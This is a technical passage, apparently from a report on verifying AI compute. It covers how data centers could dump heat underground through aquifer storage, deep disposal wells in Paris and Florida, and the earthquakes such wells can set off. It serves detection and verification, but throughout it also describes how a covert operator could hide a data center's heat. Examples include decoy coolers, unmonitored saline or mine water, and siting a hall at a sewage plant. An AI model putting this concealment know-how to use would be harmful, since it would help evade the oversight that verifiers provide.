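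*Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (Bersine, 2026) reports that storage could cut the cost of electricity for cooling by 70% at the Virginia site, or about $20 million a year. Most of the benefit to the power grid comes from small stores. *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling* (Halloran, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary analysis for Virginia, values four hours of storage at $349 million and twelve hours at $746 million, excluding construction costs. Going from a week of storage to twelve weeks added only $1 million. They note that extra underground capacity is cheap, so owners might still build large stores. But a verifier could reasonably ask why a data center needed a store that could absorb its heat for months.

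Halloran and colleagues modelled coolant supplied to the computers at 40°C, close to what recent chips accept. They set the warm wells at 40°C and the "cold" wells at 30°C, far above the natural temperature of shallow groundwater in Virginia. Unless the formation is deep enough to be warm already, the operator has to heat the ground around both sets of wells before the cycle stabilizes. A balanced store can therefore leave a lasting area of warmed ground even though it adds no further heat from year to year.

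With a temperature difference of only 10 K between the wells, carrying the full 1,000 MW takes about 24,000 litres of water a second. At 46 litres a second per well, the highest rate in the Colorado design, the site would need around 520 pairs of wells. A well field of that size would be hard to hide, and the operator would still be using coolers for most of the year.

Warmer coolant also weakens the reason for having a store. Halloran and colleagues assumed a gap of 5 K between the outdoor air and the water leaving a dry cooler, and another 5 K in the heat exchanger. Dry coolers alone can then supply 40°C coolant until the air reaches 30°C, and 45°C coolant until it reaches 35°C. In a cool country, a hall with the newest chips might need cooling from the ground for only a few hours a year, or never. Efficiency would be a weak explanation if the owner of such a hall applied to drill many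 storage wells.

Researchers at the University of Illinois made a more general case for ATES in July 2026. The National Ground Water Association's *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026) reports that Pandey, Stumpf and Lin consider the main obstacles economic and institutional, not technical. Stores cost more to build but less to run, and the oil, gas and water-well industries already have much of the drilling expertise. Illinois suits the method because it has productive aquifers, hot summers and cold winters. In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team looking to tap underground ‘thermal batteries’ to cool AI Data centers*, Stumpf compares cooling summer air from 32°C to 21°C with starting from groundwater at about 13°C.

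The Illinois proposal keeps the seasonal exchange, in which the ground stores summer heat for winter heating and winter cold for summer cooling. It does not offer a way to get rid of heat permanently.

The researchers also suggest salty aquifers, contaminated groundwater and flooded abandoned mines for storage. These would also suit a covert operator, because people do not drink such water and few neighbours would have wells in which they might notice the warming. A flooded mine may also have shafts that reach a lot of water with little new drilling. But old mines often drain into streams, where the warm water could come out.

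Nobody appears to have built one of the US designs yet. Bersine reports that the Department of Energy has started a three-year programme with four national laboratories to develop commercial-scale demonstration sites, and that it is still looking for partners. If operators adopt the technology widely, wells beside a data center will become less suspicious, and verifiers will have to pay more attention to how operators use them.

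### Operating stores in Amsterdam

The Netherlands already has working examples. Equinix, an American company that rents out server space, opened its AM3 data center in Amsterdam's Science Park in October 2012. The data center has room for 2,800 cabinets and uses aquifer thermal energy storage (ATES), according to Converge Digest's *Equinix Activates 3rd Data Center in Amsterdam* (2012).

Before the opening, Equinix's David Ellis told DatacenterDynamics that the wells would help with cooling whenever the outdoor temperature rose above 15°C. In colder weather, outdoor air would cool the hall and chill water to refill the wells. The site would need no mechanical chillers. Its neighbour AM4 later joined it. A reporter visited both buildings for *Inside the building that powers the internet* (IO+, 2026) and found the same basic arrangement. For most of the year, outside air provides the cooling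 through towers beside the building. In the hotter months, pumps draw groundwater at 10°C from wells 150 m deep and return it through a second well.

Equinix's Dutch managing director, Michiel Eielts, said the site began with 2 MW of capacity and has since grown tenfold, which would make it about 20 MW. That is well above the 2.4 MW CSIRO planned for at Pawsey, but the wells handle only part of the load for part of the year. Equinix does not appear to have published how much heat goes into and comes out of the wells. Dutch rules forbid a yearly surplus and require meters, so the regulator should have the figures.

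Some of the stored heat is extracted at another owner's building. Dubbeld and Verheggen (2018) describe in *Restwarmte datacenters voor nieuwbouw Amstel III* how Equinix and the University of Amsterdam exchange heat through their separate stores. The university's science faculty uses its own wells for heating, and the groundwater between the two systems acts as a buffer. A verifier who checked only the data center's coolers would undercount its heat.

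Such exchanges need suitable buildings nearby. The waste heat at Equinix's Amsterdam sites is around 30°C, warm enough for floor heating in a well-insulated new home but not for hot tap water. Dubbeld and Verheggen report that the energy company Nuon looked at using heat pumps to raise the temperature to the 90 to 120°C used in the city's existing heating network, but found it uneconomical. In 2018, four other Equinix data centers in the city were each releasing up to about 10 MW of heat into the outdoor air.

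The permits for AM4 show how closely a regulator can monitor even a small discharge. The building's cooling tower drains some water into a canal. *Ambtshalve Wijziging Watervergunning* (2020), a permit from the regional water authority AGV, limits the heat in this water to 0.2 MW, about 1% of the site's present capacity, and its temperature to 6°C above the canal's. Equinix has to log flows and temperatures for inspectors. AGV's *Watervergunning voor het aanbrengen van een meetpaal in primair water* (2021) approved a post in the canal for the measurements. Both permits are public, so anyone could learn from them that the site had a cooling tower, even without satellite images.

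Digital Realty, another American operator, has a similar site near Schiphol airport. The company's *Amsterdam AMS10* describes dry air coolers combined with ATES. Both companies, like the American designers, use the wells alongside outdoor equipment.

### What happens without winter chilling

Figures from Oh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the Colorado design ran with its dry coolers removed or switched off, a case they did not report simulating.

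The store normally takes in 7.6 GWh during the warm part of the year. With no coolers running, the 5 MW hall would send the store that much heat in about nine weeks. At the gigawatt site, a 1,000 GWh store would fill in six weeks. After that, the warm zone would spread beyond the area the designers had set aside for it.

At that point the system would have become ordinary open-loop cooling, which would still work because the surrounding rock is still cool. Each year the 5 MW hall would add another 44 GWh, enough to warm about 3.7 hectares of this thick aquifer by 13.5 K. Little of that heat would escape, because ground that keeps cold well also keeps heat. Halloran and colleagues cite a national assessment in which simulated stores returned 96% to 99% of their cold after five years of operation.

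If each warm well is 300 m from its cold well, the doublet formula gives thermal breakthrough after about five years at the full flow of 46 litres a second per pair. At 200 m it gives just over two years. (The heat-capacity ratio here is 0.72, because a third of this aquifer's volume is water.)

From then on, the supply would get warmer every year. Suppose half of the pumped water has come through ground warmed by 13.5 K. The supply is then nearly 7 K above its natural temperature. The hall adds another 13.5 K, so the injected water is hotter than before and warms the supply further when it returns. If the share of returning water stayed at one half, the supply would end up 13.5 K above its natural temperature. In a doublet with no natural groundwater flow, that share keeps growing, so the temperature keeps rising.

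The Colorado hall needs coolant at 21°C. The coolant leaves the heat exchanger 3 K warmer than the groundwater, so the groundwater must arrive at no more than 18°C, and it already arrives at 17.5°C. With the spacings above, the first heat would come back after two to five years, and the hall would have to shut down or find other cooling almost as soon as it did.

Chips that can run on coolant at 45°C would allow groundwater at up to 42°C, which leaves a margin of about 25 K. The supply would reach that limit once about two-thirds of the pumped water came through warmed ground. In an ideal doublet with 300 m between the wells, this would take more than 30 years. A real, uneven aquifer would probably reach the limit much sooner, but the cooling could still last longer than the computers. For a 5 MW load in a thick, permeable formation, an operator with recent chips could therefore do without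 winter chilling.

Such an operator might still register the wells as a seasonal store and install a few coolers to make the claim believable. An analyst who estimated the hall's power from the number of cooler fans would then get too low a figure. If a 5 MW hall had coolers that released only 2 MW on average, the other 3 MW would stay in the ground, and meter readings, unless falsified, would show the surplus within a year.

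An inspector could also check without the meters by visiting in cold weather. At a genuine heat store like the one in Colorado, the coolers would be running at high load and water would be coming up from the warm wells. If the pumps were still sending water down the warm wells in January, the operator would be using the ground to dispose of heat.

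## Deep wells under Paris and south Florida

Most of the systems described so far put their heat within about 300 m of the surface, where it can reach springs and other people's wells. Few wells reach a kilometre or more down, and thick layers of rock usually keep the water there apart from the aquifers above. Two formations at roughly that depth have taken in large flows of water for decades. Under Paris, heating companies pump hot water out of a limestone called the Dogger and return it cooler. Under south Florida, cities pump treated sewage into a cavernous layer called the Boulder Zone.

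### Heating Paris from a deep limestone

The Dogger aquifer lies 1,450 to 2,000 m below the Paris region and holds salty water at 56 to 80°C. Mouche, Catinat and colleagues (2025), in *Flow and thermal modeling of a geothermal doublet in a layered reservoir*, count 54 district heating plants that use it. A typical plant has a pair of wells about 1 km apart, called a doublet, and a heat exchanger that passes the heat to a network of pipes serving homes. According to *Hydraulic and thermal impact modelling*, the region had 34 such doublets in late 2010, and geothermal heat warmed about 150,000 homes. The oldest plant, at Melun, started in 1969 and was still heating about 5,000 homes more than 40 years later, though its operator had replaced both original wells.

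A doublet here usually pumps 150 to 350 m³ of water an hour, or 42 to 97 litres a second. If the network cools that water by 30 K, it extracts 5 to 12 MW. A 10 MW computing hall that warmed its water by 30 K would need to inject 80 litres a second, which a single well of this kind could take.

The limestone is about 175 m thick, but most of it barely lets water through. The permeable layers are 2 m thick on average. For the doublet at Alfortville, in the south-eastern suburbs, Mouche and colleagues assumed a total of 9.2 m of permeable rock. They calculated that the cooled water would reach the production well after 4.35 years, even though Dogger wells are typically a kilometre apart.

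That date is calculated, and operators would probably notice breakthrough only years later, because the first sign would be a drop of a fraction of a degree. By the same calculation, half of the pumped water would have come through cooled ground after 13 years, and three-quarters only after about 88. The rock above and below also warms the water as it passes, which slows the decline further. Engineers therefore also judge a doublet by the temperature of its water after 30 years.

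In *Search for chemical tracers to identify the thermal breakthrough*, French researchers used routine monitoring data and models to study whether changes in the water's chemistry could give earlier warning of the cooling. Ungemach, Antics and colleagues (2021), in *Real Time Geosteering Integrated Services*, list the cooling among the problems of the central Paris Basin, where some areas are close to overcrowded with doublets.

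### What carries over to getting rid of heat

The Paris wells extract heat, but their flows and working lives are a fair guide to how much water one deep well can accept in ordinary permeable limestone, and for how long. Ungemach and colleagues describe ageing wells that have lost part of their capacity to produce or inject water, and some that are damaged. This took decades, so it would hardly matter to a covert project that needed to run for five years.

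The way heat spreads between thin layers also carries over. Mouche and colleagues simulated two permeable layers with a tight layer between them, keeping the total thickness at 18.4 m and varying the share that was permeable. The production well's temperature over 30 years was almost the same in every case. The tight layer was thin enough to exchange its heat with the water within about a year, so it stored heat nearly as well as the permeable layers. An operator who counted only the permeable rock would therefore underestimate how much heat a thinly layered formation can hold. But the layers found in one well often don't match those in the other. At Alfortville the injection well crosses seven productive layers and the production well six, which makes the water's path hard to predict.

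A doublet takes out as much water as it puts back, so the pressure in the limestone stays about the same overall. A disposal well without a paired extraction well keeps adding water, so the pressure around it keeps rising and spreads outwards. In some places this sets off earthquakes.

Injecting 45°C water from a computing hall would cool the Dogger limestone, which is hotter than the water, although a verifier might expect it to warm the rock. Heating plants also cool the limestone, so temperature readings from a nearby deep well could not distinguish a data center's injection well from a heating company's. It would be more useful for a verifier to check whether the supposed heating plant had any customers.

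### Rock that is too hot to cool anything

The main limit on deep wells is the temperature of the rock, which under Paris rises by a little over 30 K per kilometre. Groundwater has to be at about 42°C or below to cool even recent chips, and the rock passes that temperature slightly less than 1 km down. Even at much shallower depths, the warmer water requires more pumping. At 500 m it would be at about 28°C. If it were returned at 45°C, it would gain 17 K, and the operator would have to pump nearly twice as much as from a shallow aquifer at 15°C.

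A heating network could get round this by cooling the Dogger water first. If the water left the network at 35°C, it could pass through a computing hall, warm to 45°C and go back underground. A flow of 80 litres a second would then remove 3.3 MW of heat. But the arrangement needs thousands of heating customers, and it works badly in summer, when they want little heat.

Otherwise, the operator has to take cool water from another source, pass it through the heat exchanger once, and inject it. Engineers call this once-through cooling. A 10 MW hall that warms the water by 30 K would use about 2.5 million m³ a year, roughly 15 to 20 times as much as cooling towers would use for the same hall.

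The intake is a second trace, and each possible source leaves a different one.

- **A shallow aquifer** would lose water permanently. If a fifth of its volume drains freely, 2.5 million m³ is enough to lower the water table by 1 m across 12.6 km², unless rain replaces it. Deep injection would hide the heat from neighbours with thermometers, but their wells might run dry.
- **A river or the sea** can supply the flow easily, but the operator needs a pumping station, screens to keep out fish and debris, and a pipeline. Deep injection then hides only the warm outflow.
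- **Treated sewage** is available near any large city. The utility that supplies it would know how much the hall took and where the pipe went.

### The Boulder Zone

One deep formation, the Boulder Zone, is not subject to the temperature limit. It lies about 900 m below south-east Florida in dolostone, a rock similar to limestone, and its water is about as salty as the sea. In the USGS report *Hydrogeology, Ground-Water Movement, and Subsurface Storage in the Floridan Aquifer System*, Meyer judged the zone to be perhaps one of the most permeable rock units in the world.

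Transmissivity measures how readily a whole layer passes water. It is the layer's hydraulic conductivity multiplied by its thickness. The fast gravel aquifer used in earlier examples would have a transmissivity of 2,000 m² a day if it were 20 m thick. Estimates for the Boulder Zone range from about 300,000 to 2.3 million m² a day.

One of Fort Lauderdale's municipal wells can inject at least 15 million US gallons a day, or 657 litres a second. That flow would raise the water level at the well by only about 0.3 m, using the lower estimate of transmissivity and assuming the effect fades out 10 km away. In the gravel, the same flow would raise the level by almost 50 m. In Florida, the pumps mainly have to overcome friction in the pipe and push light fresh water down into heavier salt water, which takes the pressure of about 22 m of water.

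The Fort Lauderdale well could carry 27 MW of heat with a temperature rise of 10 K, or 82 MW with a rise of 30 K, which is the heat from about 82,000 H100-equivalents. At typical Paris flow rates, carrying the same heat at the same temperature rise would take seven to sixteen injection wells.

The water is also unusually cold. At Fort Lauderdale it is 10°C, colder than the water in the aquifers above. Meyer attributes this to a slow circulation that Kohout had proposed earlier. Cold seawater enters the rock from the Straits of Florida, moves inland through the Boulder Zone and gradually warms. It then rises through old sinkholes and cracks and flows back to the sea at a shallower depth. Carbon dating supports this explanation, because the salt water is youngest near the coast and older inland.

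An operator on this coast could therefore use the Boulder Zone in an open loop, with no other water source. The table lists measured temperatures from Meyer's report. For each one, it also shows how much heat 657 litres of water a second could carry if the water came up at that temperature and went back at 45°C.

| Place | Depth | Natural temperature | Heat carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Lauderdale | 890 m | 10°C | 95 MW |
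| Miami-Dade, South District sewage plant | 910 m | 16°C | 80 MW |
| Stuart, north of Palm Beach | 1,000 m | 21°C | 65 MW |
| Everglades, about 70 km inland | 860 m | 24°C | 56 MW |
| Lee County, on the west coast | 850 m | 43°C | 6 MW |

A 10 MW hall at Fort Lauderdale would need a flow of 69 litres a second, about a tenth of what the city's well can take. For wells 500 m apart in 150 m of evenly permeable rock, the doublet formula gives thermal breakthrough after more than twelve years. But the water here runs through caverns and may touch little of the rock, so the heat could come back much sooner. The heat exchanger would also have to withstand salt water, as equipment on ships and in coastal power stations does.

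Very little of this heat would reach the surface by conduction. At Turkey Point, south of Miami, 300 m of tight rock lies directly above the permeable layers. If heat spreads about 8 m in 3.3 years, as in the wet sand example, it would take more than 4,000 years to cross that rock. The groundwater also moves slowly, at less than 18 m a year. No resident with a well could detect the heat unless warm water rose through an open path.

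Natural warmth can be mistaken for waste heat. Meyer describes wells north of Palm Beach, 240 to 370 m deep, with water about 5.6 K warmer than its surroundings. The likely cause is warm salt water rising from the Boulder Zone. As at Nesjavellir, someone who found one warm well would need older readings to tell whether the warmth was new.

Few places could offer an operator the same conditions. The rock has to be cavernous at a depth where most openings have closed, lie beneath a thick, low-permeability layer, and draw water from a deep, cold sea. Even in south Florida, the rock is cold only in a strip along the south-east coast. Elsewhere, an operator should expect hot rock and flows per well closer to those in Paris. A verifier could use published geological surveys to list the exceptions and examine large buildings above them more closely.

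### The plan for Turkey Point

Florida Power & Light (FPL) came closest to a large plan for putting a power plant's warm water into such a formation. In 2009 it applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build two more reactors at Turkey Point, Units 6 and 7. The NRC's *Environmental Impact Statement for Combined Licenses (COLs) for Turkey Point Nuclear Plant* (2016) recommended approval.

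FPL planned to cool the reactors with cooling towers, using treated sewage from Miami-Dade County's South District plant, about 14 km to the north. The water would circulate up to four times. Some would evaporate each time, leaving its minerals behind, so FPL would have to keep draining part of the water, called blowdown, and replacing it. According to the NRC's *Initial Decision* (2017), the water would reach more than 43°C in the cooling system, and the blowdown would go into the Boulder Zone through 13 wells. FPL would need only two of these at a time while the towers used treated sewage. The NRC also describes a backup supply of salt water from wells under Biscayne Bay, which probably explains the other eleven injection wells, since salt water can circulate fewer times before it must be drained.

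*NRC Staff Testimony* (Miracle, Barnhurst and colleagues, 2017) gives flows of about 1,820 litres a second evaporating in the towers and 786 litres a second going down the wells. Evaporating that much water removes about 4,400 MW of heat. If the injected water were at 43°C and the rock at 16°C, the wells would carry roughly 90 MW, or 2% of the total heat removed. Some of the injected water would probably be cooler than 43°C, so the true share would be smaller.

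The plan is therefore a precedent for injecting a large flow of warm water, but nearly all the heat would still have left through cooling towers. To put all the heat underground with a temperature rise of 30 K, FPL would have needed 35 m³ of water a second and more than 50 wells the size of Fort Lauderdale's. A computing hall would be much easier, since the two working wells could have carried away the heat from one with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

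FPL received its licences for two new reactors at Turkey Point in 2018 but put the project on hold, and neither reactor has been built. The company drilled one exploratory well, 985 m deep, and in 2013 the state allowed it to convert the well for injection. The plan produced several thousand pages of public documents but never went into operation.

### What a permit for a deep well involves

Florida's disposal wells are Class I in the federal system, and the state issues their permits. Requirements are much lighter for the shallow wells that return air-conditioning water, which usually need only an inventory form.

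An applicant must first show that the formation can accept the water and that tight rock above it will hold the water down. Where the geology is uncertain, the state requires an exploratory well. At Turkey Point, FPL's drillers collected rock fragments at least every 3 m and water samples about every 27 m. They also cut ten cores from the tight layer and measured how easily water passed through them. After building the disposal well, the owner needs a second permit to operate it.

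Monitoring then continues for as long as the well is in use. At Turkey Point, FPL planned to drill six more monitoring wells along with the other twelve injection wells. Each monitoring well would be about 23 m from an injection well, and staff would sample its water at two depths, weekly at first and then monthly. Instruments would record the flow, the injection pressure and the pressure in the sealed gap around the inner pipe, where a leak would show immediately. At least every five years, technicians would inspect each injection well with a camera, test it under pressure, release a radioactive tracer and measure the temperature all the way down.

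The Florida Administrative Code also requires owners to record the natural quality of the water in the injection zone and the monitored layers before they start. This may be the most useful rule for a verifier, because it would supply the kind of early readings that are in dispute at Nesjavellir.

A company hiding a data center could hardly get a Class I permit without telling the state why it had so much warm water to dispose of. It could claim to run a food factory or a desalination plant, but inspectors would expect to see one. If it drilled without a permit, it would need a large rig to reach a depth of 900 m. The city's disposal wells have four steel casings, one inside another, and the outermost is 1.4 m across. A 10 MW hall could use a much narrower well, but drilling it would still be far more noticeable than drilling a 100 m well in an ordinary aquifer.

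### How the injected sewage came up again

Florida has more than 180 Class I wells. The NRC reports that wastewater escaped from the injection zone at 17 of them, so the tight rock above did not always contain it.

The South District plant, which would have supplied Turkey Point, is the best-known case. *Migration of injected wastewater with high levels of ammonia* (2021), a USGS summary, describes a Miami-Dade plant that has injected treated sewage since March 1983. Its monitoring wells found raised ammonia about 300 m above the injection depth. According to Miami New Times' *Deep Well Infection*, checks required by the state revealed the first signs at the South District plant in 1994. So the leak was discovered about eleven years after injection began, even though the site was declared and had monitoring wells, and a regulator was asking for the results.

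Experts still disagreed about the cause more than 20 years later. NRC staff blamed the way the wells were drilled. Until about 1992, drillers made a narrow pilot hole and then widened it, and if the larger drill strayed to one side, it left the pilot hole open through the tight rock. Drillers now fill the pilot hole with cement before drilling the main one. An expert for the residents and conservation groups opposing the Turkey Point licences pointed instead to natural faults and collapsed caverns, which USGS surveys had found near both of Miami-Dade's injection sites.

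The NRC's licensing board sided with the agency's staff. In FPL's model, the injected water was still more than 300 m below the drinking-water aquifer after a century, and in the staff's model it rose by less than 90 m. The evidence from the exploratory well was less clear, because eight of the 14 permeability tests in the tight layer had failed. The board accepted that poor equipment seals had probably caused the failures, and noted that a repeat test at almost the same depth had worked.

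Either explanation would worry an operator who wanted to hide heat. A badly drilled well can leak even in good rock, and a covert project might have to use inexperienced drillers or rush the work. A single test well could miss a natural fault close to the site.

Regulators responded to the leaks by changing what the cities could inject. In *Revision to the Federal Underground Injection Control (UIC) Requirements for Class I* (2000), EPA acknowledged that injected or natural deep water had moved into drinking-water aquifers, which the rules forbade. Closing the wells would have left the cities with no obvious place to put their sewage. EPA's *Underground Injection Control Program* (2005) let the owners of existing municipal wells in parts of Florida keep injecting if they treated the water more thoroughly. The rule, as it now appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal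 regulations, required affected cities to control industrial waste entering their sewers and to disinfect the treated sewage to a high standard within five years.

### Heat is harder to spot than ammonia

The monitoring wells at South District detected the leak because sewage contains substances that the natural deep water lacks. A leak of clean warm water would be harder to detect. If an operator injected fresh water, a leak would still make the salty water above it less salty. If the operator circulated the Boulder Zone's own water, the chemistry would hardly change, and temperature would be the main evidence of a leak.

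Temperature is a poor substitute for ammonia as a sign of a leak here. Warm water rising slowly through 300 m of cooler rock loses most of its heat, while ammonia can travel the whole distance. Water leaking quickly through an open hole would stay warmer, but a sensor would have to be close to the leak to detect the warmth.

Hot waste rose underground in an early Florida case. From 1966 a factory in Palm Beach County injected acid waste from making furfural, an industrial chemical. The waste left the plant at 75°C and was about 50°C when injected. It first went into shallower parts of the Floridan aquifer system, the thick stack of limestone and dolostone that includes the Boulder Zone, and later appeared in a monitored layer near the top of the system. Averaged over 17 years, the injected waste carried roughly 2.6 MW of heat, assuming the surrounding rock was at about 26°C throughout. Heat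 makes water lighter, so it probably helped the waste rise. But acid dissolves limestone and may also have opened a path upward, so the case doesn't show how far clean hot water would have travelled.

Fresh water at 45°C is about 3.5% less dense than seawater at 16°C, and roughly three-quarters of the difference comes from the missing salt rather than the heat. Circulating the salt water already in the rock would therefore reduce the tendency to leak upwards, and would also give the operator a cleaner chemical record.

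Treated sewage injected into the Boulder Zone already warms it, although heat disposal is not the aim. Samples of the treated water from two plants were at 26 and 31°C, about 10 to 15 K above the natural temperature of the rock around Miami and West Palm Beach. By 1984, according to Meyer, south Florida was injecting about 112 million gallons a day, or 4.9 m³ a second. That flow would have carried between 200 and 300 MW of heat.

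A computing hall at one of these sewage plants would be unusually hard to find. The treated water is cool enough for chips that accept coolant at 45°C, and it already flows to a disposal well, so the hall would need no intake of its own. Large sewage plants also have substations and backup generators, two of the features Epoch AI looks for. If 657 litres a second passed through the heat exchanger, 10 MW of heat would warm the water by only 3.6 K, less than the temperature difference between the two sampled plants.

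The temperature measurements taken every five years might record a change of that size, but the technicians who take them are looking for leaks, and warmer sewage in a hot summer could also explain it. An inspector could get a clearer answer by measuring the water temperature before and after the suspected heat exchanger on the same day. The inspector could also check the plant's electricity bill, because 10 MW of computing would add about 88 GWh a year.

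## Injection wells noticed through earthquakes and ground movement

Heat injected a kilometre underground may take thousands of years to reach the surface by conduction, but pressure from the injected water can spread several kilometres within a few years. In some places that pressure sets off earthquakes or lifts the ground, which people who know nothing about the well may notice.

### The Army's disposal well near Denver

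The Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a guarded military site north-east of Denver, Colorado, produced chemical weapons and large amounts of contaminated liquid. In 1961 the US Army drilled a well 3,671 m deep to dispose of the liquid. The Army puts the total injected at about 165 million gallons (625 million litres). The liquid went into hard, cracked rock beneath the sedimentary layers, through the lowest 21 m of the well.

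*On Earthquakes Induced by Underground Fluid Injection* (McClain, 1970) gives the average injection rate for each period. The table converts these rates and shows how much heat the same flow could have carried at a temperature rise of 30 K.

| Period | Flow, litres a second | Heat at a rise of 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| March 1962 to September 1963 | 7.9 | 1.0 MW |
| October 1963 to August 1964 | none | none |
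| August 1964 to April 1965, without pumps | 2.9 | 0.4 MW |
| April 1965 to February 1966 | 6.5 | 0.8 MW |

Even at its fastest, the well took only a tenth of the water that a 10 MW computing hall would have to inject.

In April 1962, a few weeks after injection began, two local observatories started recording small earthquakes near Denver, where people had last felt one in 1882. By November 1965 they had recorded more than 700. Residents had felt 75 of them, the strongest of magnitude 4.3, but nobody had reported damage.

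Whitney (2019), in *Resistance in the Midst of the Anthropocene*, credits three people outside the Army with helping to find the cause. Yung-Liang Wang, a graduate student, located the earthquakes. Joseph Downey, who directed one of the observatories, was among the first to suggest a link with the well. David Evans, a consulting geologist, then compared the number of earthquakes with the volume injected and published the result in November 1965. The Army had changed the injection rate several times and stopped for almost a year, so Evans had a distinctive pattern to look for. His article *Denver area earthquakes and the Rocky Mountain Arsenal disposal well* placed most of the earthquakes within 8 km of the well.

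Other scientists were sceptical, but newspapers covered the story and a local congressman held a public hearing. The Army stopped injecting on 20 February 1966. A month later, *Geophysical and geological investigations relating to earthquakes in the Denver area, Colorado* (Healy, 1966) supported Evans. USGS scientists and their colleagues had searched seismograph records from the 1950s and found little sign of earlier activity. They had also located 62 more earthquakes in an oval area of about 10 by 5 km around the well, at depths of 4.5 to 5.5 km. Nobody had mapped a fault there from the surface.

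It took three and a half years to link the earthquakes to the well, even though the well was not secret. A geological journal had described it in 1964, and Evans had figures for the volumes injected. A covert operator would publish neither a description of the well nor the volumes. Outsiders could still discover that earthquakes clustered under a military site, but they would find it much harder to prove the cause.

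The earthquakes continued after the Army stopped injecting. The three largest came in April, August and November 1967, with magnitudes then estimated at between 5.0 and 5.5. Together with their foreshocks and aftershocks, they released several times as much energy as all the earlier earthquakes combined. The August earthquake alone caused more than $1 million of damage, although later estimates put its magnitude at only 4.8 or 4.9. Another earthquake, of magnitude 3.5, came in May 1970, more than four years after the last injection. An operator who shut down a well before an inspection therefore could not count on the earthquakes stopping.

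### How water pressure makes a fault slip

A fault is a break along which one body of rock can slide past another. Slow movements of the Earth's crust push the two sides along the fault, while the surrounding rock presses them together. Friction holds the fault in place until the push along it exceeds its strength. Water in the rock presses outwards on the sides of the fault and so reduces the stress that clamps them together. The pressure of this water is the pore pressure. If the sides are not cemented together,

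strength = friction × (clamping stress − pore pressure)

When an operator injects water faster than the rock can carry it away, the pore pressure rises and weakens the fault. If the fault was already close to slipping, it slips. McClain points out that the water does not lubricate the fault, since the friction coefficient, which is between 0.6 and 1.0 for most rocks, stays the same. Nearly all the energy of the earthquake was already stored in the strained rock.

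Hsieh and Bredehoeft (1981), in *Reservoir analysis of the Denver earthquakes*, found that earthquakes occurred where the pressure had risen above a critical level. Wesson and Nicholson (1987), in *Earthquake Hazard Associated with Deep Well Injection*, put that level at 3.2 MPa (about 32 times atmospheric pressure) above the natural pore pressure. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, that increase lowers a fault's strength by 1.9 MPa. At the bottom of the Arsenal well, the pressure rose by as much as 14.6 MPa.

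This also explains the late earthquakes. After the Army stopped injecting, the pressure fell at the well but kept spreading through a long, narrow zone of cracked rock. By 1967 the earthquakes were mostly 4 to 6 km from the well. McClain suggests that earlier slips had lengthened some of the cracks, and longer cracks can produce larger earthquakes.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the Rangely oil field, also in Colorado, where researchers could control the pressure. They calculated that faults would slip at a pore pressure of about 26 MPa. Earthquakes became more frequent when the pressure exceeded roughly 27.5 MPa and less frequent when it fell below that.

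Permeable rock, such as the Boulder Zone under Florida, takes the same flow at lower pressure, so wells in it are less likely to cause earthquakes. Ordinary groundwater cooling is also unlikely to cause earthquakes that people feel, because it uses permeable layers near the surface, where stresses are usually low. But a shallow well can cause tiny earthquakes if the pressure is high enough. At a salt-mining well 426 m deep near Dale, New York, seismographs recorded up to 80 earthquakes a day, none above about magnitude 1. The operator was injecting water at more than 5 MPa, and the earthquakes quickly died down when the pressure fell.

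### What a doublet changes

In a doublet, pressure rises around the injection well and falls around the production well, and the two changes nearly cancel at a distance.

Suppose a 10 MW hall injects 80 litres a second into a confined formation with a transmissivity of 100 m² a day, one-twentieth that of the gravel aquifer in earlier examples. With a typical storage coefficient of 0.0001, standard well formulas give a pressure rise of about 0.19 MPa 5 km away after one year, and the pressure keeps rising. If a production well 500 m from the injection well removes the same flow, the rise 5 km away is only about 0.01 MPa and soon levels off. At the injection well, though, the pressure still rises about two-thirds as much as it would without the production well, so a nearby fault could still slip.

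A change in temperature can make a fault slip even when the pressure does not rise. At The Geysers, a steam field in California, the steam pressure fell by about 0.1 MPa a year, yet the number of earthquakes nearly doubled after energy production began. Wesson and Nicholson report that the rock may have shrunk as it cooled, which changed the stresses on nearby faults. But the ground was also settling as the operators removed steam, and minerals left behind in the cracks may have increased friction, causing faults that used to creep to slip in jerks, so it is unclear how much cooling contributed.

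A computing hall would cool the deep limestone under Paris but warm most shallower rock. If rock with a stiffness of 10 GPa warms by 30 K and cannot expand sideways, the extra stress is roughly 4 MPa, similar to the critical pressure rise at Denver. This stress can clamp a fault more tightly or push it towards slipping, depending on the stress's direction. It acts mainly in and around the warmed rock, so it is less likely than pressure to reach a large fault. For a 10 MW hall, the warmed rock might extend a few hundred metres in the first year.

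### Oklahoma and the effect of injection rate

In 1987 Wesson and Nicholson knew of only one waste-disposal well in the United States, at Denver, that had been conclusively linked to significant earthquakes. They noted that small earthquakes elsewhere might have gone unnoticed for lack of nearby seismographs. The situation changed after 2009, when oil and gas companies in Oklahoma and neighbouring states were injecting much more salty wastewater. In 2011 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake damaged the area around Prague, Oklahoma.

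In *High-rate injection is associated with the increase in U.S. mid-continent seismicity*, Weingarten, Ge and colleagues (2015) compiled records of 187,570 injection wells in the central and eastern United States. They linked a well to an earthquake if the well was in use at the time and within 15 km. Linked earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the mid-continent rose from 1–7 a year in the 1970s to more than 650 in 2014, while other earthquakes stayed at about 10 to 25 a year.

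The injection rate mattered most. In four states with good records, 61% of the disposal wells that had injected more than 300,000 barrels in a month were linked to an earthquake, compared with 40% of those that had never exceeded 10,000. Of the 45 wells that had exceeded a million barrels in a month, 34 were linked to an earthquake. The total volume injected over a well's lifetime made no clear difference. Many of the links are probably coincidence, since even wells with low injection rates often had one.

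A rate of 300,000 barrels a month is 18 litres a second, which carries only 2.3 MW of heat at a temperature rise of 30 K. A 10 MW hall using a single disposal well would inject about 1.3 million barrels a month, more than almost any well in the study. The operator could spread the flow over five wells, but the pressures from neighbouring wells add up.

Weingarten and colleagues also found evidence that balanced pumping is safer. Disposal wells were more than 1.5 times as likely to be linked to earthquakes as wells that inject water to push out oil, where companies usually extract fluid at the same time. Low pressure at the top of the well did not guarantee safety. Several hundred of the linked wells needed no pressure there, because the weight of the water in the pipe was enough to push it into the rock.

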